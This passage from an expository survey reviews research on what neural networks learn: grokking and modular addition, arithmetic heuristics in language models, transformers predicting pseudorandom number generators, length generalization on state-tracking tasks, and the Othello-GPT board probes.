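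Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power's million-step run did not use it. Nanda's networks, however, never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning a pressure towards simpler solutions. The random choice of examples at each step of Power's training may have had a similar effect. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) explain why generalization comes late. They prove that early in training, while a network still behaves like a simpler kind of learner, it cannot do well on modular addition unless it sees a fixed share of all the pairs. After this stage, it can do well with fewer pairs.

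Grokking is not limited to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced it to the size of the weights, and they used this finding to induce it with images, language and molecules and to eliminate it in arithmetic tasks. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has found an exact rule. The inductive bias here is a preference for small weights. On this table, it favoured a general method over memorization, but it did not favour the steps of the program that made the table.

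### Withholding a block of pairs

The held-out pairs in these experiments come from the same small table as the training pairs, and every number from 0 to 112 occurs many times in training. The network has no embeddings for numbers above 112, so nobody can test it on them. Its near-perfect score on the held-out pairs is therefore not out-of-distribution generalization in the narrower sense of the term.

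A network can also answer some held-out pairs just by ignoring the order of the numbers. If 80 + 50 is in the training set, it can give the same answer for 50 + 80. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports that when networks trained on a random third of the table for addition modulo 61, about 800 of the 2,494 held-out pairs appeared in the training set in reverse order. Reversed pairs don't explain Nanda's result, though, because with 30% of the table in training, about 70% of the held-out pairs did not appear there in reverse, and the network answered nearly all of them correctly.

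Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, devised a harder test that stays within the range of the training numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, but left out a square block of 441 neighbouring pairs centred on 50 + 50. Every number still appeared in training, as part of other sums. A network that had learned the rule should have been almost as accurate inside the block as outside it, but GPT-2 was right near the edges of the block and wrong in the middle. It made the same kind of error on addition modulo 113. When Hu and colleagues instead chose the held-out pairs at random, GPT-2 reached 100% accuracy with a smaller training set. The errors in the middle disappeared when the block was only 10 numbers wide, but persisted when the range was extended to 500, and also appeared with the larger models Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

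Hu and colleagues found that training GPT-2 to add digit by digit before giving its answer changed which sums in the held-out block it could solve. It could then solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. No training example contained that step. The model had learned to combine familiar steps in new ways, but it didn't work out an unfamiliar step from the general rule.

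Hu and colleagues repeated the test on small grokking networks, using Zhong's settings for addition modulo 59 and leaving out a block 16 numbers wide, about 8% of the table. All five networks had holes, even though, unlike GPT-2, they had not learned from ordinary text first. The numbers in this setting are arbitrary symbols, so the networks initially can't detect any closeness between the pairs in the block. The block is special because a group of numbers in first position never occurs with the same group in second position during training.

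This is the most important evidence against a simple reading of the grokking results. A complete rotation method would have no hole, since it needs only the positions of the two numbers on their circles. These networks either learned something else or learned the rotations imperfectly. Hu and colleagues did not examine the weights, so it is unclear which. Although a network can learn to use rotations from random pairs, training may not find that method whenever the data would allow it.

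Changing the network's design may help. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) built sines and cosines into the attention component and report that this reduced the holes. As in the earlier sine experiment, researchers supplied part of the structure in advance.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text that also covers many other subjects, and the numbers in ordinary addition have no upper limit. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models complete short problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, they isolated a part of the network that accounted for 96% of the full model's performance on problems the model solved correctly. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough for the arithmetic.

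Most of these neurons followed simple heuristics. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. If another responded to results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get a boost from both. When the right answer is 158, many small boosts like these combine to give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics, and described the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics" that is neither a general algorithm nor a memorized table. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that the neurons' roles stay much the same whether a problem appears in symbols, words or computer code, though less so for division.

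Language models also represent numbers on circles. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark described a helix-shaped number code that combines circles with a direction for the number's size. The circles typically have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that using several circles at once is therefore not limited to small networks trained only on modular addition. The helix is at least partly compatible with the heuristics, since a neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 tracks the circle with period 10, and one that responds to a range of answers tracks size.

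In 2025, Anthropic described a similar division of labour in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the sum and a parallel one to compute its last digit.

The closest comparison with the small networks comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, in which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", which require addition modulo 12. The model adds 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary decimal addition, then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate August by six places, even though it represents the months on a circle.

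Their evidence comes from copying activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the question about August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Copying from questions whose answer was March led to 3 or 15, depending on the sum before conversion to a month. Even when the model had answered the original question wrong, as with twenty months after October, the copied activity produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and failed at the conversion. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, which form separate groups for different periods.

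For this task, Llama keeps the sum before it wraps around, which the rotation method for modulo 113 does not. In that respect, its internal state is closer to that of a program that adds first and subtracts afterwards. One likely reason is that Llama already had a decimal adder from its general training and could reuse it, while the small network had only the modular table to learn from. Even with this adder, Llama could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, and most of its errors on moderate calendar questions involved going past the end of the cycle.

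Long sums show more clearly whether a model has a rule for addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that all did poorly as the numbers grew longer. In these three models, between 63% and 92% of the errors came from shifting one number relative to the other or from misjudging a close carry, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. The close-carry errors looked largely independent. If a model misjudges each close carry with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 40, that is about 67%. A rule that is almost right in each column can therefore appear exact on short sums and fail on long ones.

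*The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It used probes to study how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The probes could first read each column's digit sum and the carry into it at about the same stage, which suggests that the model computes them in parallel. School addition settles the carries one at a time from right to left. The probes could also read a continuous quantity that gives the carry when rounded down. A model that relied on such an estimate would make most of its errors where the estimate is close to a whole number, as in a close carry. The two papers studied different models, and this evidence comes from probes, so the connection is a guess.

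Hu and colleagues improved models' results on long sums by putting a short program for column addition into the input and training the models to quote and carry out each line. Llama-2-7B, trained this way on numbers of up to five digits, got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when it trained on written working without the program. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to exceed 95% on twelve-digit sums. The models' written output follows the steps of column addition, but only because people supplied those steps. The models chose the right line of the program each time, and the remaining errors came from carrying it out, such as losing a digit while copying a list.

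## Pseudorandom number generators

A pseudorandom number generator is a program whose output looks random although a fixed rule determines every number. One of the simplest kinds, the linear congruential generator, multiplies the latest number by a, adds c and takes the remainder after dividing by m. This rule, x → (ax + c) mod m, is short enough to compare easily with what a network does. The rule never changed in the modular addition experiments, but here each sequence can have its own a and c, and the network sees only the earlier numbers.

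### Short cycles in the digits

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the sequence that starts at 1 runs through all 16 possible numbers before it repeats. It begins:

| Number | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0001 | 1000 | 1011 | 1010 | 0101 | 1100 | 1111 | 1110 |

The last binary digit alternates between 1 and 0. The last two digits cycle through 01, 00, 11 and 10, repeating every four steps. Because 16 is a multiple of 4, the remainders modulo 4 follow their own smaller generator, x → x + 3 mod 4. Whenever m is a power of 2 and the sequence includes every number from 0 to m − 1, the last k digits repeat every 2ᵏ steps.

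A predictor can use these cycles without knowing a or c. The fifth number, 5, is 4 more than the first. Adding 4 to the second, third and fourth numbers gives 12, 15 and 14, which are the next three, and adding 4 modulo 16 continues to give the number four places later. This works because four steps of the generator combine into one, x → a⁴x + c(1 + a + a² + a³) mod m. Since a⁴ is 625, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16, four steps add a constant.

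Algebra finds a and c more quickly. The first two differences in the sequence are 7 and 3, so 7a must equal 3 modulo 16. Only a = 5 satisfies this, which gives c = 3, so anyone who knows the modulus needs just three terms. *How to Predict Congruential Generators* (Krawczyk, 1990) describes an earlier method by Boyar that also finds an unknown modulus, and offers another that never finds a and c. This second method writes the latest number as a weighted sum of earlier ones, then applies the same weights to the numbers that followed them to predict the next number. In the example, 11 × 1 + 6 × 8 = 59, which is 11 modulo 16. The numbers after 1 and 8 are 8 and 11, and 11 × 8 + 6 × 11 = 154, which is 10 modulo 16, the correct next number. So even a hand-written program can predict the sequence perfectly without recovering the generator's coefficients.

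### A fixed modulus

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on many such sequences. In their easier task, the modulus was fixed and the test sequences used values of a and c absent from training. Every test sequence went through all m numbers before repeating, far more than the network could see at once. For m = 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention component learned the task from 100,000 sequences.

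Two-layer networks, each trained on a single modulus, handled moduli up to 2³², about 4.3 billion. Their training set combined 1,024 values of a with 1,024 values of c, giving about a million sequences of 512 numbers. At 2³², only one of five runs reached and kept 100% accuracy. These larger networks received each number as four base-256 digits, which gave them part of the structure in advance, whereas the small networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol and had to discover the digits themselves.

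The networks discovered patterns in the numbers' binary digits. In the network for modulus m = 2,048, the direction along which the embeddings varied most separated odd numbers from even ones, and the next two directions separated the remainders modulo 4. Accuracy jumped when the number of earlier terms reached a power of 2, and at each jump the network began to predict more binary digits correctly.

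The jumps come from the attention component, which attends most strongly to the number that is the largest possible power of 2 steps back. With 100 earlier terms, that is the number 64 steps back, which has the same last six binary digits as the number to be predicted. The component also attends to the number 32 steps back, and faintly to several others. When Tao and colleagues removed all but the strongest link, the network still copied the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones. Restoring the second link improved the copying but did little for the high digits, so those must depend on the faint links. After the attention step, each neuron supports a regularly spaced set of answers, and the sets overlap at the right answer, much as the circular number codes do in modular addition.

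With enough earlier terms, the network produces the same outputs as the generator, but by different steps. The generator needs only the latest number, while the network reads numbers from much earlier in the sequence and copies digits from them. The 64-step relation follows from the recurrence, but using it does not require knowing a or c individually. Finding the generator's state inside the network would show little here, because the generator's changing state is the latest number, which the network receives as input.

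The network's errors also differ from those of a program that computes ax + c. The number of earlier terms needed for 100% accuracy grew roughly as the fourth root of m, so a modulus 16 times as large required about twice as many terms. The algebraic method needs three terms for any power of 2. With a modulus of 2³², the network did consistently worse on multipliers mathematicians had selected for good statistical quality than on arbitrary ones, although both kinds would be equally easy for someone who had worked out a and c.

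### Networks that follow the recurrence

*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proves that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can run the generator directly. The attention head multiplies the latest number by a, c is added, and the small network that follows takes the remainder after division by m. But this construction has a, c and m built into its weights, whereas every sequence used to test Tao's networks had new values.

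Networks can also learn a recurrence itself if there are few rules to learn. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences in which each number depends on the previous two, such as qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₂ modulo 127. In one version, a tag before each number named the rule to apply. After training, they replaced the sequence with random numbers but kept the tags. In all four runs, the network always applied the tagged rule correctly to the last two numbers. A network that relied on long cycles would fail this test, because random numbers have none.

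These networks therefore use the same two numbers as the process, though the test does not show how they combine them. The small number of rules probably matters, because a network can store two rules in its weights but not every combination of a and c. The digit cycles, however, are common to all full-period generators with a given modulus. But when Chen and colleagues hid some of the numbers during training, half of the runs no longer followed the rule consistently, even on complete inputs.

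For longer rules, the networks could learn more than one exact formula. If each number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the previous number minus the number four places back. The two formulas agree on every valid sequence from the fifth number on, but not on arbitrary inputs. For example, given 4, 1, 2, 5, the first formula gives 8 and the second gives 6. The experimenters could tell which formula a network used by fitting formulas to its outputs on random inputs.

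Which rule the networks learned depended on how soon an equivalent shortcut became available. Networks readily learned a shortcut that worked after the first few predictions and struggled with the original rule, but they learned the original rule directly when the shortcut required a much longer history. For one rule with an early shortcut, multiplying the penalty for errors on the first prediction by 40 made the network use the original rule throughout, because the shortcut can't make that prediction.

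### An unfamiliar modulus

In Tao and colleagues' harder task, the test modulus was also missing from training, and networks needed at least three layers to succeed. The largest experiment trained six-layer networks on 32,768 moduli between 1,024 and 65,536, with 128 multipliers for each. These networks could predict sequences with unseen moduli up to about 65,536. The number of earlier terms they needed to reach 60% accuracy grew roughly as the modulus raised to a power between 1/4 and 1/3.

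A network that isn't given the modulus can't determine in advance which digits will have short cycles. For m = 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², the useful digits are those in base 2, 3 and 7. In a smaller network, different attention components in the first layer grouped numbers by their remainders modulo different factors, such as 3, 4 and 14. Disabling the component for 14 destroyed the network's accuracy on the base-7 digits for this modulus, but accuracy on the base-2 and base-3 digits stayed above chance.

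Another component estimated the modulus m by attending to the largest numbers so far, since every number in the sequence is smaller than m. On one sequence with m = 2,048, its output was closest to the embedding of 2,033. When the experimenters replaced that output with one from a sequence with m = 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024. This is good evidence that the network represents and uses at least an approximation of m, a hidden parameter of the generator. Tao and colleagues offer a hypothesis for how a rough estimate could be enough. If the network has already found that the last five binary digits repeat, m should be a multiple of 32, and the multiple closest to 2,033 is 2,048. They don't know exactly how the network computes the higher digits.

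The networks first learned to copy sequences that repeated within the context window. Much later, they learned to predict sequences with longer periods, and their accuracy on unseen moduli rose at the same time, which is another case of grokking. Networks trained only on sequences with short periods never generalized, presumably because they could already get the right answers by copying.

This is real generalization to new members of a family. Training included many moduli close to the test moduli, but close moduli can produce very different sequences. Starting from 1, the rule x → 5x + 3 gives 1, 8, 11, 10 modulo 16 and 1, 8, 13, 8 modulo 15, so a network that treated the two moduli as nearly the same would soon make wrong predictions. To succeed on a new modulus, the network must have learned something that the generators share, though this may be the structure of their digits rather than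 the rule to multiply and add.

### Generators with a hidden state

Practical generators often conceal these cycles. In a permuted congruential generator, a hidden state follows the linear rule, and the program scrambles each state before outputting part of it. Suppose the state is 10110110. One method XORs the two halves, 1011 and 0110, to get 1101. It then reads the first two digits of the state, 10, as the binary number 2 and rotates 1101 by two places to get 0111. Sixteen different states produce this same output. Because the top digits of the state control the rotation, every digit of the output takes the full m steps to repeat.

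Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on several generators of this kind. With 16-digit states and 8-digit outputs, a network trained on one type predicted almost perfectly after 128 terms, again for unseen values of a and c. A single network trained on all the types together exceeded 90% accuracy after 512 terms. Even when a simpler generator released only the top binary digit of its state, the network predicted the 256th output with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

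The networks needed about half the square root of m terms to reach 90% accuracy, or 128 terms for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²², the largest modulus tested. Tao and Barkeshli estimate that about five outputs contain enough information in principle to determine a, c and the state, so the networks are far from extracting all of it. NumPy, a widely used software library, uses a generator of this kind with m = 2¹²⁸ by default. If the trend continued that far, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ terms.

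The embeddings partly reflect how the generator works. In a network trained on the method above, the main direction tracked how many zeros a number has in binary, and the second tracked how many runs of zeros it has. Rotating the digits changes neither count if the last digit is treated as next to the first, so the embeddings capture properties that rotation preserves. However, the first four directions together explained only about 15% of the variation. In the network trained on all the types, activity in the third layer clearly differed by type after 128 terms, although the training data didn't label the types.

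Accuracy again jumped at powers of 2, and the first layer often attended to positions 64, 128 or 256 steps back, so the network probably still uses some form of the cycle method despite the scrambling. Unlike in the linear case, a match between the network's internal state and the generator's could be interesting here, because to infer the hidden source the network would have to reconstruct numbers that never appear in its input. The evidence doesn't establish such a match, because embeddings that suit the rotation step are compatible with many ways of predicting the output. Tao and Barkeshli leave the full mechanism to future work.

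### Beyond the training range

The unseen moduli in Tao's experiments were within the training range or, at most, at its upper edge. The small networks had no symbols for larger numbers. The six-layer networks represented each number as two base-256 digits, so a number above 65,535 would need a third digit, which never appeared in training. The networks' success is therefore not out-of-distribution generalization in the narrower sense, and it doesn't show whether the same method would work for larger moduli.

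Networks did not extend easily to larger permuted generators either. Direct training on m = 2²⁰ stalled, reaching only 4% accuracy at the 640th term after 75,000 steps. Tao and Barkeshli reached 97% by starting from a network trained on m = 2¹⁸ and initially mixing in a few sequences from that smaller modulus. The program for the larger modulus is hardly any longer, so program length again does not predict how hard a rule is to learn. The embeddings learned on the smaller modulus helped, but the network still needed much more training on the larger one.

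*Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested transformers on a related task, using sequences made by adding two repeating sequences and keeping the last digit of each sum. For example, the cycles 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2 combine to give the cycle 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. Transformers did poorly both on new combinations of familiar cycle lengths and on longer cycles. More data or larger networks helped with the new combinations but made little difference for the longer cycles.

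A network may also learn different groups of moduli at different times. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) describes a network that computed powers modulo numbers up to 100. Late in training, its accuracy on the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose from 20% to 100% within 25 epochs, so it seems to have learned something specific to multiples of 23 at that point. If Tao's networks also depend on separate components for particular factors, they should be least accurate on moduli whose factors were rare in training, even within the training range.

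## State machines tested on longer inputs

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. Parity needs two states, even and odd. A 1 switches the machine to the other state, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. The machine starts at even, so on reading 1011 it passes through odd, odd, even and odd. Another program could count all the 1s at once, get 3, and check whether 3 is odd. Both programs give the same outputs, but the machine has only two states, while the count can grow with the input.

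Longer inputs are an unusually clean out-of-distribution test because the symbols and the rule stay the same and the process only runs for more steps. In the experiments on pseudorandom numbers, by contrast, a modulus above the training range would have needed an extra digit that did not appear in training. The test is slightly less clean for transformers because they usually receive a code for each item's position, and longer inputs include new codes.

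### Fewer layers than steps

A recurrent network reads one item at a time and applies the same weights at every step to the new item and its own previous internal state, so it can run a state machine directly. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the items in its input, so it cannot use one layer per step. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can still simulate a state machine with fewer layers than steps.

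Liu and colleagues' construction combines updates instead of states. The updates in 1011 are flip, keep, flip, flip. The first two combine into flip and the last two into keep, and those results combine into flip, which turns even into odd. Each round halves the number of updates, so seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols. The construction works for every finite-state machine, and its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps T. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T.

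Many machines have shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. One transformer layer can compute parity, because attention can add up the bits and the small network after it can convert the total to even or odd. Another example is a walker in a corridor who stays put when a step would lead into a wall. Because a collision makes the sum of all the steps differ from the walker's position, a network can instead find the last contact with a wall and add up only the steps since then. Liu and colleagues found attention patterns of this kind in a trained network.

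Shuffles of five objects are harder to track. No transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can do it for inputs of every length, unless two classes of circuits that complexity theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems in a similar way, from looking up facts that never change to tracking unrestricted updates.

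Training does find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 symbols labeled with the correct state after each symbol. For every machine, the best network exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The networks can't have memorized the answers, because they saw at most a million sequences and there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits.

But success depended on the inputs looking like the training data. About 99.8% of random 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 ones, so a network that counts ones would almost never have had to learn whether 80 is even. When the experimenters changed the proportion of ones, accuracy on parity fell, and it was worst for counts that were rare in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings. Randomly shifting the position codes during training, so that training included the later codes too,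 helped but did not fix this. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy throughout.

These errors are consistent with a network that counts, and so depends on a variable that the state machine doesn't have. Counting and then checking whether the total is odd is correct for every input, like the formula n(n+1)/2, but an ordinary network can fail at the check because it has to learn the answer for each total separately. Liu and colleagues note that units with a repeating output, such as a sine, would remove the need for this.

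### Two mechanisms for tracking shuffles

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each shuffle in a sequence of 100. They found two mechanisms. The *associative* mechanism combines neighbouring stretches of shuffles, as in the parity example, so each layer covers a much longer stretch than the one before. The *parity-associative* mechanism first works out whether the shuffles so far amount to an even or an odd number of swaps, which for five objects cuts the possible arrangements from 120 to 60. It then combines stretches to find the right arrangement.

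To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle, and copied its activity for an opening stretch of one sequence into its run on the other. The effect of the first shuffle reached exponentially further along the sequence in deeper layers, whereas it would have moved one position per layer if the models applied one shuffle per layer. Probes could likewise read the correct arrangement for exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers. A linear probe could also read the parity well before the last layers in parity-associative models, but only at the final layer, or nowhere, in associative models. The parity-associative models had attention components that picked out the odd shuffles, and during training they learned the parities before the full arrangements. Li and colleagues point out that each mechanism should leave these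 signs, but that other mechanisms might leave them too.

Associative models generally handled longer sequences. But models of both types were perfectly accurate only up to about the length of their training sequences, and then accuracy dropped steeply. In parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct at lengths where the arrangement was already wrong, so the combining step failed first. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which mechanism a model acquired, and training on parity first made the parity-associative one more likely.

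The researchers found no evidence that any model simulated the shuffles one by one. The intermediate values mostly don't match the state of the process either, because a combined stretch of shuffles specifies how to rearrange any starting order. It gives the current arrangement only when the stretch goes back to the start of the sequence.

### Earlier designs with repeated steps

Some older networks had repetition built in. The Neural GPU, introduced in 2015, applies the same layers n times to an input of length n. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained it to add 20-digit numbers. The successful networks got more than 99% of much longer random sums right, even though a single wrong digit counted as an error.

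Neural networks trained to add decimal numbers failed on long carries. Adding 1 to 9,999,999 sends a carry through seven digits. In random decimal sums, each extra digit makes a carry about ten times rarer, so random tests almost never include long ones. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 decimal adders that differed only in their random seeds. For 94% of them, the error rate passed 50% at carries of 7 to 9 digits. About 5.5% didn't pass that rate until carries reached at least 33 digits, and the best one didn't until 112. Adding long carries to the training data helped with carries of 20 digits, the longest that fit in the training numbers, but usually not with carries of 30. A network that multiplied random 100-digit numbers almost perfectly could also compute 2 × 2, but got it wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it.

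The Neural GPU performs enough steps for column addition at any length, so a lack of computation can't explain these failures. More likely, training on random sums hardly ever penalized a carry rule that failed when a carry ran past several digits.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, made a much broader comparison. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they need. Some need only a finite set of states. Others need a stack, which gives access only to its top item, or a tape that a program can read and write anywhere. The researchers trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. These are the best scores on four of the tasks, where guessing gives 50%:

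| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | LSTM | Recurrent + stack | Recurrent + tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | States only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | Tape | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Multiply in binary | Tape | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

Every design failed at multiplication, probably because the number of steps it needs grows with the square of the input length, and none of these networks performs that many.

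On the parity task, the internal states of the recurrent network formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the latest bit. Two states would have been enough, but the four still distinguish the running parity, which is the true state of the process. The network with a stack reversed strings by pushing each symbol onto the stack and then taking them off. Delétang and colleagues did not edit these internal states to confirm that the networks used them, and small numerical errors could still build up beyond 500 symbols. The design also explains part of the networks' success, because a recurrent network already has the form of a state machine and training only has to supply the rule.

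### Writing the steps down

Language models now often write out intermediate steps before answering. Each written state becomes an input for the next step, so a transformer can perform more steps on a longer problem. Liu and colleagues had already found that a transformer trained to write down each state, and biased towards attending to recent items, computed parity perfectly on longer strings.

Writing out each step is not enough to make a model generalize to longer inputs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, fine-tuned a small language model to write the arrangement of five objects after every swap. It was perfect at 32 swaps, the longest sequences in its training data, but got 35.6% right at 64 swaps and 0.8% at 256, which is the rate expected from guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. Each step is easy, but the model may have failed to find the right swap as the list grew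 longer.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, used more than 200,000 training runs to measure whether networks reuse one solution at different lengths. For addition modulo 5, they found the smallest training set needed to learn each length from 2 to 10 separately. They divided the total size of these sets by the number of examples that one network needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio above 1 means that examples of one length help with the others. Transformers had ratios near or below 1 in every format. With written steps the ratio was 0.28, so one network for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate networks combined.

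Recurrent networks had ratios far above 1, except when they had to write all the running sums after reading the whole input, which required recalling every number from a single internal state. Ratios were high in the same cases where networks succeeded on longer inputs. To learn parity on strings of up to 30 bits, with the answer given after every bit, a transformer needed about 11,700 strings and an LSTM needed two.

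State-space models are recurrent networks with a simpler update, in which each item selects a matrix that multiplies the internal state. To track parity, the state can be a single number that starts at 1 and changes sign at every 1 in the input. For the input 1011, the number becomes −1, −1, 1 and then −1. The models in this study that could use any matrix shared what they learned across lengths, much as LSTMs did. Mamba, a popular state-space model with more restricted updates, did only slightly better than transformers in two formats and about as badly with written steps. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) likewise warns that recurrence alone does not guarantee state tracking.

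### Transformers that loop

A transformer can also repeat its layers. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained such looped networks to track 2 to 10 swaps of five coloured balls, with one loop per swap. Their best network got 99.4% of sequences right at 11–19 swaps and 35.1% at 20–40, but was near chance on longer ones. An ordinary 12-layer transformer got 38.1% right at 11–19 swaps and 0% at 20–40.

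The form of the input mattered as much as the loops. A smaller looped network scored 90.6% at 11–19 swaps when each swap was a single symbol and there were no position codes. Adding standard position codes lowered its score to 18.0%, and also describing each swap in several words lowered it to 0.3%.

Looping also does not determine what each loop should compute. Wang and colleagues trained loop k to give the arrangement after k moves, and rescaled the internal activity after every loop to keep its size from drifting. Their model, trained on at most 32 moves, averaged 95.5% at 512 moves. Without the rescaling, similar models failed at about twice the training length. Most models trained only on the final answer also failed early, though one worked up to eight times the training length.

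The successful model follows the steps of the process, but the experimenters prescribed those steps. A variant received less help. Its training data contained only final answers, and the targets for its earlier loops were the model's own answers to the opening part of each problem. Trained on up to 16 moves, this variant still reached 85% accuracy at 256 moves when asked about one of the five objects.

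Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, instead passed the final internal state at each position to the next. On sequences of swaps eight times as long as those in training, their network was 97% accurate, while an ordinary transformer was less than 1% accurate. When they passed the state only once every four items, accuracy on 64-bit parity stayed at 99%, but accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%. Four swaps are much harder to process in a single step than four bits, because the network has to apply swaps in sequence but can count bits in any order.

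### When networks learn the steps

These results suggest that a network recovers a step-by-step process when its architecture can easily express one step and reuse it at every length. How easily it can express a step depends partly on its built-in operations. For example, many algorithms repeatedly pick the largest of several values, but standard attention gives every item some weight. If one item scores 5 points higher than the rest, it gets about 95% of the weight among 8 items but only 13% among 1,024. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, replaced this weighting with operations based on maxima and sums. On longer inputs, scores rose from 3% to 68% for finding the k-th smallest number in a list, and from 45% to 95% for finding the outer points of a set. Both are still below the 100% that a network would score if it had recovered the exact algorithm.

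The right steps also have to be easy to learn compared with the other solutions available in training. Wang and colleagues started one looped model from a network that already solved short problems in a single pass. It kept that solution and failed at about 1.4 times the training length. When they started the same design from an ordinary language model and trained it in the same way, it reached 16 times the training length. A network may therefore be able to express the right steps but never learn them, because a shortcut already gives the right answers on all its training data.

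Teaching a network the steps doesn't always help, either. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, compared networks on 30 classical algorithms, such as sorting and graph search. One design averaged 60.0% on larger inputs when it trained only on the answers, and 51.0% when it also trained on the algorithms' intermediate values. Some tasks have no single sequence of steps to recover. For example, a program can explore many routes in parallel to find out whether one point on a road map can be reached from another. On this task, none of the looped models that Wang and colleagues trained generalized to inputs more than 3.5 times the training length.

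## Othello boards and Manhattan streets

A board game or a street map is also a state machine. The state is the position on the board or the place on the map, and each move leads to another state. Many of the networks that researchers tested on longer inputs had learned from examples that gave the correct state at every step. The Othello and taxi-route networks were trained only on moves, so any representation of the board or map inside them must have come from learning to predict the next move.

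### A board inside the network

Two players play Othello on 64 squares, with four discs already in the centre. A player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. Those discs then change colour. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can reply with C6, which turns that disc white again. D5 never appears in the list of moves, although the disc there has changed colour twice.

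In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each square was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed which squares are neighbours. In new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't have picked legal moves by memorizing games. A second network, trained on championship games between people, picked an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

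Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% they misclassified on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%. These probes can do some of the computing themselves, but they still misclassified about 26% on the untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to read.

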